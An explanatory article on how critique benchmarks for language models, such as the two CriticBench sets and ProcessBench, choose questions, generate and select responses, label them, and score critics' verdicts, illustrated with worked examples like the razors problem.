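# Critique benchmarks for language models: how sets of questions, answers and correctness labels are built, scored and read

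## What a critique benchmark contains

A critique benchmark tests whether a language model can find errors in answers to questions. Its builders collect questions, have language models answer them, and label each answer right or wrong. They then show the model under test each question and answer without the label, and count how often its judgment matches the label.

*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defines critique ability as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries". Luo, Lin and colleagues wrote this definition because earlier projects had used the word "critique" for many forms of output, each specific to one task, without defining it. What counts as a flaw depends on the task. It may be a wrong calculation or a bad inference in mathematics, or a syntax error in code.

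The definition covers finding a flaw but not fixing it, which is a separate skill. *CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) also scores this skill by having a model write a corrected response after its critique and checking the result. The definition also assumes that the question is sound and the flaw is in the response. *MMPCBench* (2026) drops that assumption and tests whether models that handle both images and text notice defects in the user's input, such as a missing premise.

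### The discounted razors

Luo and colleagues print an item whose *query*, or question, is about a shopper named Heather. Her razors come four to a pack at 4 dollars a pack, the shop gives a second pack free with the first, and she has a coupon for 2 dollars. If she takes two packs, how much does each razor cost in cents? The query comes from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems.

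The *response* is the answer being critiqued, including any reasoning that leads to it. The response in this example calculates that two packs hold 2 × 4 = 8 razors and that Heather pays 2 × 4 − 2 = 6 dollars. It then divides 6 ÷ 8 to get 0.75 dollars per razor and gives 75 as the answer. This charges Heather for both packs, but one is free. She pays only 4 − 2 = 2 dollars, so each razor costs 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25 dollars, or 25 cents. The arithmetic in the response has no mistakes, so someone who checked it without rereading the question would mark the response correct.

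The *generator*, the model that wrote the response, was PaLM-2-L, the largest of five PaLM 2 models that Luo and colleagues used. The *label* is the benchmark's record of whether the response is correct. Here it is "incorrect" because 75 does not match GSM8K's reference answer.

The *critic* is the model under test. It receives the query and the response but neither the label nor the reference answer. Luo and colleagues prompt it with a few finished examples, after which it produces an analysis and then a conclusion. The analysis is the *critique*: for the razors it points out that the second pack was free and works the price out again as 25 cents. The conclusion is the *verdict*, here "incorrect". Verdict and label agree, so the critic gets the item right. (Luo and colleagues use one word, "judgment", for both the label and the verdict. It pays to keep the two apart, since the whole test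 consists in comparing them.)

PaLM-2-L was also the critic for the razors item, which makes it a case of *self-critique*, where one model is both generator and critic. The model left out the free pack when it solved the problem but caught the omission when it reviewed the solution. This is a small counterexample to the argument that self-critique should be hard because a model able to see a flaw would not have produced it. But it is one example that the researchers chose for a figure, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

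### Missed errors and false alarms

A benchmark needs correct responses as well as incorrect ones, because a critic can go wrong in two ways.

| | The label is "correct" | The label is "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| **The verdict is "correct"** | sound response accepted | **missed error** |
| **The verdict is "incorrect"** | **false alarm** | error caught |

If the critic had accepted 75 cents, that would have been a missed error. Rejecting a response that reached 25 cents by sound steps would have been a false alarm.

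Luo and colleagues' benchmark contains 1,617 correct responses and 1,617 incorrect ones. A critic that returned "incorrect" for every item would catch every error but also reject every correct response, so its accuracy would be 50%. A critic that returned "correct" for every item would catch no errors and have the same accuracy. Because overall accuracy doesn't distinguish these critics, some researchers report accuracy separately for items labeled "correct" and items labeled "incorrect", as *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) does.

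The plain names are worth keeping because statistical terms such as "false positive" can refer to opposite errors in different papers. Lin and colleagues treat "this response is wrong" as the positive finding, so a false positive in their scoring would be a false alarm, a correct response that the critic calls wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats the critic's agreement with the answer as the positive prediction, so a false positive there is a wrong answer that the critic endorsed.

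Some false alarms come from errors in reasoning rather than caution. In the debate experiments, critics of programming-contest solutions sometimes traced the code step by step, got it wrong, and built an objection on that trace. Critics almost never fabricated objections this way on ARC, another question set in the same study. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained critics at OpenAI to comment on code and found that longer critiques covered more of the real problems but were also more likely to include invented bugs and trivial complaints.

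### Verdict, place and explanation

So far the critic has only had to decide whether the response is right. A benchmark can also require the critic to locate the error or explain it. In the razor example, the verdict is "incorrect", the error is in the sentence that puts the bill at 6 dollars, and the explanation is that the second pack is free. The next sentence divides 6 by 8 correctly, but its result is wrong because the bill is wrong. This is one reason why *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has critics identify the earliest wrong step.

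A critic can reach the right verdict for a wrong reason. Suppose it rejected the razors response because it thought the coupon applies to each pack. Its verdict would match the label, but its explanation would be false. A benchmark that records only verdicts would still give it full credit. Luo and colleagues score this way. They have the critic write an analysis but count only the final verdict. They defend this by citing earlier work on models that reason in writing before they answer, which found that good intermediate reasoning and right conclusions were closely correlated. That may be true on average but not for a given item, and with only two possible verdicts, a critic has a fair chance of being right for a bad reason. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) treats right verdicts with bad reasoning as a failure to look for in models that examine software for security holes, and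 argues that two-way accuracy does not reveal it.

Locating an error is also a separate skill. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models often failed to locate a reasoning error but could correct it once told where it was. *SymDiag* (2026) points out that comparing final answers cannot show where in a chain of steps the reasoning failed, and that it accepts a response that reached the right answer by faulty steps.

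Written explanations also raise the problem of who judges them. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) split the work into deciding whether an answer has flaws, writing a critique of it, and deciding whether that critique is valid. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) define a critique as a claim together with a *witness*, a piece of evidence that a judge can verify from a short excerpt of the answer. A failing test case is a witness against a program, and a counterexample is one against a lemma. For the razors, the witness would be the term 2 × 4 in the bill, set beside the words of the offer. "The pricing looks wrong" is true but would not qualify as a critique, because it comes with no witness.

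A model may also correct an error without writing a critique. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports experiments that inserted errors into the written reasoning of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models as they worked on mathematics problems. It identifies a direction in the models' internal activity that helps them detect such errors and correct them in the final answer. A critique benchmark measures what a critic returns when prompted for a verdict, the location of an error or an explanation, so it does not record this ability.

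### What people want the measurement for

One use is automatic grading. Many tasks have no answer key, and human graders are slow and expensive, so developers use a model to grade. *WritingBench* (2025), a test of writing, uses a critic trained on 50,000 examples to read a query, a response and a set of criteria, then return a score from 1 to 10 with a written justification. The grader's mistakes affect every ranking it produces, and a critique benchmark helps estimate those mistakes using items where the truth is known.

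If a critic can tell good responses from bad ones, its verdicts can also be used to train a second model. The critic's errors do more harm in training than in grading, because training pushes the model towards whatever the critic rewards, including wrong answers that the critic regularly misses.

In 2023, the hope that drew most attention was self-correction, in which a model reviews and improves its own work without help. *Double-Checker* (2025) tests for this ability with a prompt that tells the model to criticise each step of its solution and conclude "right" or "wrong". The model stops if it concludes "right" and revises if it concludes "wrong". If it misses an error, the wrong answer stands, and a false alarm makes it start reworking a correct answer.

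In early 2024, Lin and colleagues had fifteen models criticise and then correct the responses in their benchmark, about 48 percent of which were correct to begin with. After correction, the average fell to about 46 percent. When they used the labels to restrict correction to wrong responses, it rose to 55 percent. The restricted figure could not have fallen below 48 percent, because the correct responses were left unchanged, and the gap between the two results most likely comes from correct answers that the models made wrong. These are old models, and GPT-4 improved the responses even without the labels, but the comparison shows how much self-correction depends on judging correctly which responses are wrong.

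In 2023, Luo and colleagues improved accuracy on GSM8K with a more modest use of self-critique. Models sampled 64 answers to each problem, discarded those they judged incorrect if the vote was uncertain, and chose the most common remaining answer. PaLM 2's accuracy rose from 91.3 to 92.7 percent, and GPT-4's rose from 95.8 to 96.2 percent.

The last purpose, human supervision of work that people find hard to check, is the one that connects these benchmarks to AI safety. Developers train many language models on people's ratings of the models' outputs. McAleese and colleagues argue that this method is limited because even experienced experts will eventually be unable to tell whether an output is right. Research on this problem is called scalable oversight, and critics are among its simplest tools. A critic points to a possible flaw, and a person decides whether it is real.

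The scheme relies on a specific alleged error being easier to check than a whole answer. Marro and colleagues give the example of a fifty-page proof, where a reader who cannot certify the whole proof may still be able to check whether one disputed step follows from the step before it. A confirmed error proves the answer wrong, but the absence of one means only that the answer survived the critics who attacked it. How much assurance that gives depends on how often those critics miss errors. Critics can also raise false alarms, and McAleese and colleagues warn that an invented bug can lead a person into a mistake they would not otherwise have made.

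### The name CriticBench

Two benchmarks are called CriticBench, and they are referred to here as Google CriticBench and Tsinghua CriticBench, after the institutions where most of their authors worked. Luo and colleagues published Google CriticBench in October 2023. It has 3,234 items in mathematics, code and question answering, and its headline score is accuracy. Lin and colleagues published Tsinghua CriticBench in February 2024. It has about 3,800 items from 15 datasets, covers five kinds of reasoning, and scores critics by F1, a measure that focuses on the incorrect responses.

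The two CriticBench benchmarks are easy to confuse because both take queries from GSM8K and from HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but their scores are not directly comparable. Authors do not always say which CriticBench they mean, though the reference they cite usually makes it clear. Zheng and colleagues, for example, compare ProcessBench with the Tsinghua CriticBench.

A third project, by Tian Lan, Wenwei Zhang and colleagues, was also called CriticBench at first and is now called CriticEval. A copy of its introductory page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, still links to a dataset under the old name.

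### The order of a builder's decisions

The builder of a critique benchmark first chooses the tasks, and the choice depends on how the responses will be labeled. Luo and colleagues used only tasks where a program can check correctness by comparing numbers, running tests on code or matching a multiple-choice option. The builder then decides which generators to use, whether to collect their natural errors or plant errors on purpose, and which responses to keep, since an obvious error does little to distinguish a strong critic from a weak one.

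Then the builder labels the responses. Labels for whole responses are enough to score verdicts, but scoring whether a critic locates an error requires a label for the first wrong step. In ProcessBench, several human experts labeled each solution. Next, the builder writes the prompt for the critics and decides how to weigh missed errors against false alarms. If the written critiques also count, the benchmark needs a grader for them, and the builder must check that grader too. The responses chosen at the start determine much of what the score can mean, since a benchmark whose responses are all wrong can't measure a false-alarm rate.

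## Choosing the tasks and the questions

Builders of critique benchmarks usually take their questions from datasets that other researchers published to test how well models answer, because those datasets come with reference answers or tests. The choice of dataset largely determines what kinds of error the responses will contain.

Luo and colleagues chose only tasks that a program can check because they wanted to build Google CriticBench with as little human labor as possible. They also set criteria for difficulty, variety and licensing.

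The difficulty criterion was a reaction to a practice common in 2023, when developers trained weaker models such as Alpaca and Vicuna on the outputs of stronger ones. The weaker models copied the stronger ones' style and did well in casual conversation, but they fell behind on complex tasks. Luo and colleagues therefore avoided chat and chose tasks that need analysis and reasoning. But this evidence was about how well models answer, and tasks that separate models as answerers may not separate them as critics. For example, on their code task in 2023, even the strongest critic without instruction training judged only 54 percent of the programs correctly, which is close to chance.

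To choose varied tasks, the Google CriticBench team looked at the abilities that Google and OpenAI had tested in the technical reports for PaLM 2 and GPT-4. They accepted only datasets with permissive licenses, such as MIT and Apache. This ruled out summarization datasets like XLSum, which consist of news articles that a benchmark might have no right to redistribute. Even so, *CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists Google CriticBench as unreleased in its comparison of existing benchmarks.

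### GSM8K, HumanEval and TruthfulQA

Luo and colleagues settled on GSM8K for mathematics, HumanEval for code and TruthfulQA for question answering.

Wrong responses to GSM8K mostly come from mistakes in reasoning or arithmetic. In one problem, Joseph spends 500 dollars in May and 60 dollars less in June, and the task is to find the total. A smaller PaLM 2 model added 60 to 500 and answered 560 dollars. The query contains everything a critic needs to find this error, so the critic can redo the sum and get 940 dollars. Luo and colleagues suggest that this is why larger models were better at criticising their own GSM8K solutions.

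HumanEval has 164 handwritten Python problems. Each gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. Luo and colleagues typically looked for code that mostly works but fails on unusual inputs. One problem asks for a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A program that compared only neighbouring numbers would pass both examples in the description. It would fail on the list 1.0, 5.0, 1.1 with a threshold of 0.3, because 1.0 and 1.1 are not next to each other. A critic that cannot run the code has to think of such an input to catch the error. Luo and colleagues note that judging code without running it is often hard even for expert engineers.

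TruthfulQA has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of a misconception. A response to such a question can reason correctly from a false premise, and a critic with the same misconception will accept it. Luo and colleagues think this is probably why PaLM 2 models of every size did about as well as random guessing when they judged their own TruthfulQA answers. They did not test this explanation directly, for example by having the critics answer the questions and checking whether they gave the same wrong answers.

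Even the prompt they wrote for the generators contains a false belief of this kind. One of its worked examples includes the claim that Venus is, on average, the closest planet to Earth. Venus comes closer to Earth than any other planet, but Mercury is closer on average. A critic that relied on common knowledge would probably accept the example.

The three parts of the benchmark are about the same size, but they use very different numbers of questions. HumanEval's 164 problems supply 1,082 items, because Luo and colleagues took up to one correct and one incorrect response per problem from each of four generators. Each problem appears in six or seven items on average, so a critic that misunderstands one problem may get several items wrong. This makes the result less certain than it would be with 1,082 separate problems.

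### Many kinds of reasoning or one subject

Lin and colleagues built the Tsinghua CriticBench from a broad set of 15 established datasets so that they could compare how well a model criticises answers with how well it answers the same questions. They used small datasets and well-known subsets in full, and usually drew 300 questions at random from each of the other datasets.

| Kind of reasoning | Source datasets and number of items | Total |
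|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | GSM8K 250, MATH 500, AQuA 254, TabMWP 300 | 1,304 |
| Commonsense | CSQA 300, AmbigNQ 300, StrategyQA 229, HotpotQA 300 | 1,129 |
| Symbolic | Penguins 146, Colored Object 250, Date 250 | 646 |
| Coding | MBPP 300, HumanEval 164 | 464 |
| Algorithmic | Object Counting 250, Repeat Copy 32 | 282 |

The mathematical problems range from grade-school arithmetic to the competition problems in MATH, and TabMWP adds problems about tables. The symbolic tasks involve reading a small table about penguins, working out the positions and colors of objects, and calculating dates. The algorithmic tasks test attention to detail. In one Repeat Copy query, the model must write "all cars eat gas" four times, leaving out words that start with a vowel on the odd-numbered repetitions.

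The category names can be misleading. HotpotQA counts as commonsense, but one of its questions is which Florida county contains a city on the highway that passes a certain wildlife refuge. Common sense won't help a critic much here, because it needs to know the fact or look it up. The algorithmic category is mostly Object Counting (250 of 282 items). Repeat Copy has so few items that a single one changes a critic's accuracy on it by about three percentage points.

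The overall score also depends on the mix of tasks. Mathematics and commonsense make up almost two thirds of the 3,825 items, so a critic could do poorly on algorithmic tasks and still get a respectable total. Critics in early 2024 did score far lower on algorithmic tasks than on the others. The best argument for covering several subjects is that a single-subject benchmark would have missed this gap.

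ProcessBench covers a single subject, mathematics, in depth. Of its 3,400 items, 400 come from GSM8K and 1,000 each from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The last two sources include problems at the level of international olympiads. Zheng and colleagues argued in 2024 that earlier benchmarks either used problems that had become too easy for recent models or recorded only whether the final answer was right.

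Keeping to one subject makes it easier to see how difficulty affects critics' performance, because the subject doesn't change at the same time. It also simplifies the labeling. Zheng and colleagues needed people to find the first wrong step in each solution, and they could recruit mathematicians with doctoral-level training for the whole set. Doing the same for 15 datasets would require different experts for each field. But a ProcessBench score doesn't show how well a critic reads code or checks a historical claim.

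CriticEval covers more tasks outside reasoning than either CriticBench. Its nine tasks are summarization, translation, question answering, general chat, harmlessness, two mathematics tasks and two coding tasks. In one mathematics task the model reasons in words, and in the other it writes a program to get the answer. The critic sees the results of running the code in only one of the coding tasks. *MM-CRITIC* (2025) extends the approach to models that handle images as well as text.

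In some newer benchmarks, the flaw is in the user's query. For *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) planted defects in requests for recommendations, such as a condition that the available data cannot confirm. Eleven models detected these defects about half the time on average. *MMPCBench* does something similar with queries that combine text and images, and its fourteen models pointed out only about a third of the defects.

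| Benchmark | Domain | Difficulty | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google CriticBench (2023), by Luo and colleagues | Mathematics, code, question answering | Grade-school sums, short functions, common misconceptions | 3,234 |
| Tsinghua CriticBench (2024), by Lin and colleagues | Five kinds of reasoning | Simple counting to competition mathematics | 3,825 |
| CriticEval (2024), by Lan and colleagues | Nine tasks, including writing and chat | Mixed, with responses at four levels of quality | 3,608 for written critiques |
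| ProcessBench (2024), by Zheng and colleagues | Mathematics | Grade school to olympiad, mostly the harder end | 3,400 |
| *MM-CRITIC* (2025) | Tasks with images and text | Mixed, with responses from large and small models | 4,471 |
| *MMPCBench* (2026) | Flawed queries with images and text, nine disciplines | Includes adapted olympiad problems | 3,146 |
| RPCBench (2026), by Chen and colleagues | Flawed requests for recommendations, five domains | Everyday requests | 4,623 |

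The benchmarks are similar in size, but their items differ. Each ProcessBench item is a solution in which the critic must find the first wrong step, while each RPCBench item is a request with no response.

### What the demand for checkable answers leaves out

A program can compare two numbers, but it can't reliably tell whether a summary is faithful or an essay is well argued. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that free-form tasks such as summarization and translation are hard to check automatically. They point to language models as possible graders, but leave improving them to others.

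People need a critic least when a program can already check the answer, but results on checkable tasks are still useful if the skill carries over to other work. It may not carry over evenly, since Lan and colleagues found that models had more difficulty giving feedback on mathematics and code than on the other tasks in CriticEval.

Another gap is the critique of long texts. The queries in GSM8K, HumanEval and TruthfulQA are short, and the average solution in each part of ProcessBench has between five and nine steps. Items this short don't test whether a critic can keep track of definitions and claims that are far apart, or notice when a later passage contradicts an earlier one, as it would have to in a long report or a fifty-page proof.

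Questions with several defensible answers are also difficult to include. The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which Luo and colleagues used, allows only one correct option per question. One of its questions is "Who are you?", and the options include "I am an artificial intelligence" and "I am a computer". The key marks only the first as correct, although a language model could reasonably choose either. Lin and colleagues include open questions. One example question in their prompt is who helped Lewis and Clark on their journey. The accepted response gives Sacagawea as its answer, but other members of the expedition would be just as correct.

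Adding more options can make this worse. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for defects in multiple-choice datasets, including MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and MMLU-Pro, a harder revision with extra wrong options written by a model. They estimated that an option marked wrong was in fact correct in 10 percent of MMLU questions and 22 percent of MMLU-Pro questions. In one question about how an atomic number changes, "zero" is marked correct in the answer key but "does not change" is marked wrong. In a critique benchmark, a critic that accepted the second answer would be scored as having missed an error.

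Lan and colleagues include free-form tasks in CriticEval by scoring the quality of each response instead of marking it right or wrong. Human raters assigned these scores with help from GPT-4, and the benchmark compares the critic's scores with theirs. Rating responses this way takes far more labor than running a program, and CriticEval has only about 100 queries per task. Lan and colleagues leave the use of software tools, tasks that depend on extensive knowledge, and the detection of fabricated claims to future work.

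### Questions that critics may have seen before

Critique benchmarks often reuse the same public datasets. GSM8K, HumanEval and TruthfulQA all date from 2021. In March 2026, *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* still used GSM8K and a 500-problem subset of MATH. It also tested error detection on ProcessBench, which takes some of its questions from GSM8K and MATH. Results from several benchmarks can therefore depend on the same few sources.

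Reuse also increases the risk of *contamination*, where test questions appear in a model's training data. Lan and colleagues took their queries from the test portions of public datasets, partly to avoid this. This only works if developers keep those questions out of training, which is difficult once copies have spread across the web.

Balepur and colleagues checked for such copies in samples from twelve multiple-choice datasets. They searched the web for each question with its answer and used GPT-5 to check whether the results contained the item. They found 47 percent of the TruthfulQA questions online. This is probably an undercount, because the method missed many copies that human searches found, while 86 percent of the items it flagged were really online. But a question on a web page is not necessarily in a model's training data.

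Ten models averaged 76 percent on the TruthfulQA questions that the search had found online and 78 percent on the rest, so they had no visible advantage on the copied questions. On MMLU they averaged 85 percent on the questions found online and 75 percent on the rest, a large difference in the direction expected from memorisation. Neither comparison isolates memorisation, since copied questions may be easier or harder than others. Copies that the search missed would also tend to hide a real effect. Removing the questions found online did not change the ranking of the ten models.

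These results concern models that answer questions. A critic's situation is slightly different because it judges new text that a generator wrote for the benchmark. Remembering the correct answer helps a critic more with some tasks and labels than with others.

Remembering the answer could help a critic a great deal on a mathematics item with a label for the whole response. A critic that remembered 25 cents as the answer to the razors problem could reject 75 cents without reading the reasoning. The same shortcut works for multiple-choice questions. It is less useful for code, because two correct programs can look very different, and a critic that remembers one solution still has to work out whether the program it is judging behaves the same way.

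Remembering the final answer is also less useful when the benchmark labels individual steps. Zheng and colleagues found wrong steps in 3.5 percent of the GSM8K solutions that reached the right final answer, and in 51.8 percent of those from Omni-MATH. A critic that only compared final answers would miss 7 of the 207 faulty GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench, but 259 of the 759 faulty ones from Omni-MATH. It also could not locate the error in the solutions it rejected. Remembering a full worked solution would help more, since the critic could compare the steps.

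Indirect evidence suggests that access to the answer helps with criticism. The mathematicians who labeled ProcessBench became hesitant when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions. Lan and colleagues gave GPT-4 the correct answers when it drafted critiques of mathematics and code, because it had struggled with those responses. But knowing the answer does not guarantee a correct verdict. Lin and colleagues found cases where a model answered a question correctly and also corrected a faulty response to it, but gave the wrong verdict on the response. A direct test would compare critics on questions they had and had not seen in training, and none of these studies did this.

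New questions are the obvious remedy, but they need new reference answers. Altering existing questions takes less work, and MMPCBench did this to plant its flaws. Publishing a benchmark creates a further risk because its labels become public too. The ProcessBench and Tsinghua CriticBench data are freely available online, and a critic trained on them could have learned the correct verdicts, including the location of the first wrong step.

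## Generating and selecting the responses

Published questions come with reference answers, but a critique benchmark also needs responses to those questions, and some of the responses must be wrong. To build Google CriticBench, for example, Luo and colleagues started from a very large pool of responses, kept fewer than one in two hundred, and published the rules they used.

### From 780,000 responses to 3,234

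The generators were PaLM 2 models in five sizes, which Luo and colleagues call XXS, XS, S, M and L. For code they added PaLM-2-S\*, a version of the S model that Google had trained further on data containing more code. All of these models had been pretrained to predict the next piece of text but not tuned to follow instructions, so each prompt had to be text the model could continue. For GSM8K, the prompt contained eight solved problems followed by a ninth for the model to solve. For HumanEval, the prompt was just the unfinished function, and the researchers cut the output off where the function ended.

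The TruthfulQA paper tested models by comparing the probabilities they assign to the answer options, which gives a choice but no reasoning. Luo and colleagues instead had the models write an analysis and then pick a numbered option, so that a critic would have reasoning to examine.

Luo and colleagues drew 64 responses per query from each model for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and 100 for HumanEval. Responses to the same query differ because the model picks each word partly at random. A setting called *temperature* controls the randomness, and they set it higher for code (0.8) than for the other two tasks (0.6). After removing empty and invalid outputs, they had about 780,000 responses. That total fits the sizes of the datasets. HumanEval's 164 problems, with 100 samples from each of six models, give 98,400 responses, and TruthfulQA's 817 questions, with 64 samples from each of five models, give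 261,440. The remaining 420,000 or so correspond to roughly 1,300 GSM8K problems, the size of its test set.

A program then labeled every response, and Luo and colleagues cut the pool down in three steps:

1. They kept at most one correct and one incorrect response for each combination of query and generator. This left about 15,000.
2. They removed the responses from the XXS and XS models because the quality was very low. (They still used these models in a separate experiment on self-critique.)
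3. They kept only queries of moderate difficulty, which left 3,234 items.

The first step could have left up to about 23,000 responses if every generator had produced both correct and wrong responses to every query. But a generator supplies only one kind for any query that it always or never answers correctly.

| Part of Google CriticBench | Generators | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
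| GSM8K | PaLM-2-S, M, L | 568 | 568 | 1,136 |
| HumanEval | PaLM-2-S, M, L, S\* | 541 | 541 | 1,082 |
| TruthfulQA | PaLM-2-S, M, L | 508 | 508 | 1,016 |
| All | | 1,617 | 1,617 | 3,234 |

The even split comes from choosing responses in pairs, one correct and one incorrect. Pairing also prevents a critic from using the query's difficulty or PaLM-2-S's style to predict the label, because both responses in a pair answer the same query and come from the same generator. The critic has to base its judgement on something specific to the response.

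The three steps cut some parts of the benchmark much more than others. HumanEval could have yielded at most 656 pairs (164 problems times four generators), and 541 remained. GSM8K could have yielded nearly 4,000, but only 568 remained. The code part therefore contains most of what the generators produced, while the mathematics part is a narrow selection.

### Convincing wrong answers

For each query and generator, the builder has to pick one incorrect response from possibly dozens. A random pick would often contain an obvious error, so Luo and colleagues looked for *convincing wrong answers*, a term they took from Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. These answers look plausible but are wrong, often because of one subtle error in otherwise sound work.

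They measured how convincing a wrong answer was by counting how often the model gave it, rather than by asking people. Suppose a model answers a query 100 times and gives the answer x in 50 responses, y in 40 and z in 10, and x is correct. The most common wrong answer is y, so they would pick the incorrect response from the 40 that end in y, not the 10 that end in z.

This should work because a critic may make the same mistake as the samples. Random slips, such as writing 2 × 4 = 9, can happen anywhere and lead to scattered answers. When many samples arrive at the same wrong answer, something about the query probably causes the mistake, as the free second pack does in the razors problem.

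An answer's frequency shows what the generator tends to write, but using it to pick hard test cases assumes that the generator's common mistakes will also mislead a critic. This assumption is safest when critic and generator are similar models. A critic from another family may easily spot PaLM 2's most common mistake, or may share it because both models learned from similar text. Luo and colleagues report no test in which critics judged both the most common wrong answers and randomly chosen ones, so it is unknown how much harder choosing common wrong answers made the benchmark.

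Counting doesn't work for code, because two programs that behave identically can look completely different. Luo and colleagues instead picked the incorrect response from the programs that pass the most unit tests without passing all of them. In their example, a problem has ten tests and five sampled programs. One program passes all ten, two pass eight and two pass five, so the incorrect response comes from the two that pass eight. This measure depends on the quality of the tests, since a function that returns true or false can pass a fair share of them by luck.

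#### Why longer responses were more likely to get in

Several responses usually share the chosen answer, and their reasoning may vary a lot in quality. Luo and colleagues favoured the longer ones when selecting both correct and incorrect responses, but only in GSM8K and TruthfulQA, where the responses contain written reasoning.

The method, called softmax sampling, gives each response a weight of e^(length ÷ T), where T is a temperature that the researchers choose. The chance of picking a response is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. For GSM8K, length is the number of sentences and T is 2, so an eight-sentence response has a weight of e^4 and a four-sentence response has a weight of e^2. The longer response is therefore about 7.4 times as likely to be picked, which gives it a chance of about 88 percent if these are the only two candidates. Most choices involve more than two.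 If there are one eight-sentence response and 39 four-sentence ones, the chance of picking the longer response is about 16 percent, compared with 2.5 percent if every response were equally likely.

For TruthfulQA, length is the number of characters and T is 40. A response with 80 extra characters, about one line of text, has the same 0.88 probability of being chosen over a shorter one. With 200 extra characters, it is chosen more than 99% of the time, so this part of the benchmark consists largely of the longest responses available.

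The preference for longer responses rests on a finding by Yao Fu and colleagues that responses with more reasoning steps are more often correct. It makes sense for correct responses, because a longer one is less likely to have reached the right answer by luck or faulty reasoning. The argument is weaker for incorrect responses. The finding was about how often long responses are right, and it doesn't follow that a long wrong response is more persuasive than a short one. A longer response also gives the critic more steps in which to notice a mistake. In some datasets, longer solutions are wrong more often. In the part of ProcessBench taken from Omni-MATH, solutions with an error average 8.6 steps and correct ones 7.4, perhaps because harder problems need longer solutions. Applying the preference to both correct and incorrect responses at least reduces the risk that length reveals the label,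 which matters if critics treat length as a sign of quality.

### Measuring the difficulty of a query

The last step selects queries. Luo and colleagues wanted to drop queries that models nearly always answer correctly, because they are too easy to be informative. They also wanted to drop those that models nearly always answer wrongly, because these may be too hard for any current model or have a wrong reference answer.

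A simple majority vote among the samples is too crude for this. If all 100 samples say x, the vote is x. If 51 say x and 49 say y, the vote is still x, but the model is close to undecided. Luo and colleagues defined three quantities that capture the difference:

- The *uncertainty rate* is the frequency of the second commonest answer divided by the frequency of the commonest. It is 0 when all samples agree and 1 when the top two answers tie. For a split of 51 to 49 it is 0.96.
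- The *certainty score* is the negative logarithm of the uncertainty rate. It is 0 at a tie and grows as the commonest answer pulls ahead. When all samples agree it has no finite value.
- The *correctness rate* is the frequency of the correct answer divided by the frequency of the commonest wrong answer. Above 1, a majority vote gives the correct answer. Below 1, it gives a wrong one.

The uncertainty rate and the certainty score can be calculated without a reference answer, even for questions that nobody has solved. Luo and colleagues selected queries using the correctness rate, which does require a reference answer. They looked for values near 1, where the model gives the correct answer about as often as its most common wrong answer.

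Take again the 100 samples that split 50, 40 and 10 between x, y and z. The uncertainty rate is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8, whichever answer is correct. The correctness rate depends on the reference answer:

| Correct answer | Correctness rate | Kept under the GSM8K rule? |
|---|---|---|
| x, with 50 samples | 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 | Yes |
| y, with 40 samples | 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8 | Yes |
| z, with 10 samples | 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2 | No |

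For GSM8K, Luo and colleagues kept queries with a correctness rate between 2^−1.5 and 2^0.5, or about 0.35 to 1.41. This range favours hard queries, because the most common wrong answer can be up to 2.8 times as frequent as the correct answer, while the correct answer can be at most 1.4 times as frequent as the wrong one. For TruthfulQA they raised the upper limit to 2^1.5, about 2.83, so either answer can be up to 2.83 times as frequent as the other. They chose these limits partly to get about 1,000 items from each dataset, so items just inside the limits are not meaningfully different from items just outside.

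A correctness rate of 1 also doesn't determine how often the model is right. If 16 of 64 samples are correct, 16 share one wrong answer and the other 32 are scattered among other wrong answers, the rate is 1 although the model is right only a quarter of the time.

Code has no most common wrong answer, so Luo and colleagues divided the number of correct programs by the number of incorrect ones. A rate of 1 means that half the programs are correct. They removed problems with a rate above 1, but HumanEval is so small that they set no lower limit. A problem that a generator solved once in 100 attempts can therefore remain. They acknowledge that this may make the code part harder than the other two.

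Luo and colleagues checked whether queries that are harder to answer are also harder to criticise. On data without this last filter, PaLM 2 critics were more accurate on queries where the model was more certain of its answer. Selecting queries on which a model is less certain therefore selects items that are harder to criticise, at least for PaLM 2. However, hard items also tend to contain a larger share of wrong labels.

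Removing easy queries and obvious errors can also go too far. The purpose was to separate stronger models from weaker ones, but in 2023 every pretrained model of medium size or smaller scored close to chance on all three parts. The benchmark separated the largest PaLM 2 model from the rest on mathematics and question answering, but the smaller models' scores barely differed. Luo and colleagues took this as a sign that critique ability emerges only in large models. The selection probably contributed, since it removed the items that small models were most likely to judge correctly.

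### Do the printed examples follow the rules?

Luo and colleagues print scores for four items, which allows a small check. The check is my own calculation and does not come from their paper.

| Item | Certainty score as printed | Correctness rate as printed | Range for this part | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heather's razors (GSM8K) | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.35 to 1.41 | Yes |
| Joseph's spending (GSM8K) | 7.86 | 2.97 | 0.35 to 1.41 | No |
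| Numbers closer than a threshold (HumanEval) | none | 1.08 | up to 1 | No |
| "Who are you?" (TruthfulQA) | 4.00 | 16.00 | 0.35 to 2.83 | No |

The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm in the certainty score, but it can be inferred from the numbers. When the correct answer is also the most common one, the certainty score is the logarithm of the correctness rate. For "Who are you?" the logarithm of 16 is 4 in base 2 and 2.77 in the natural base, so the base must be 2. The razors item also fits base 2, since a ratio of 13 to 14, which rounds to 0.93, gives 0.11 in base 2 and 0.07 in the natural base.

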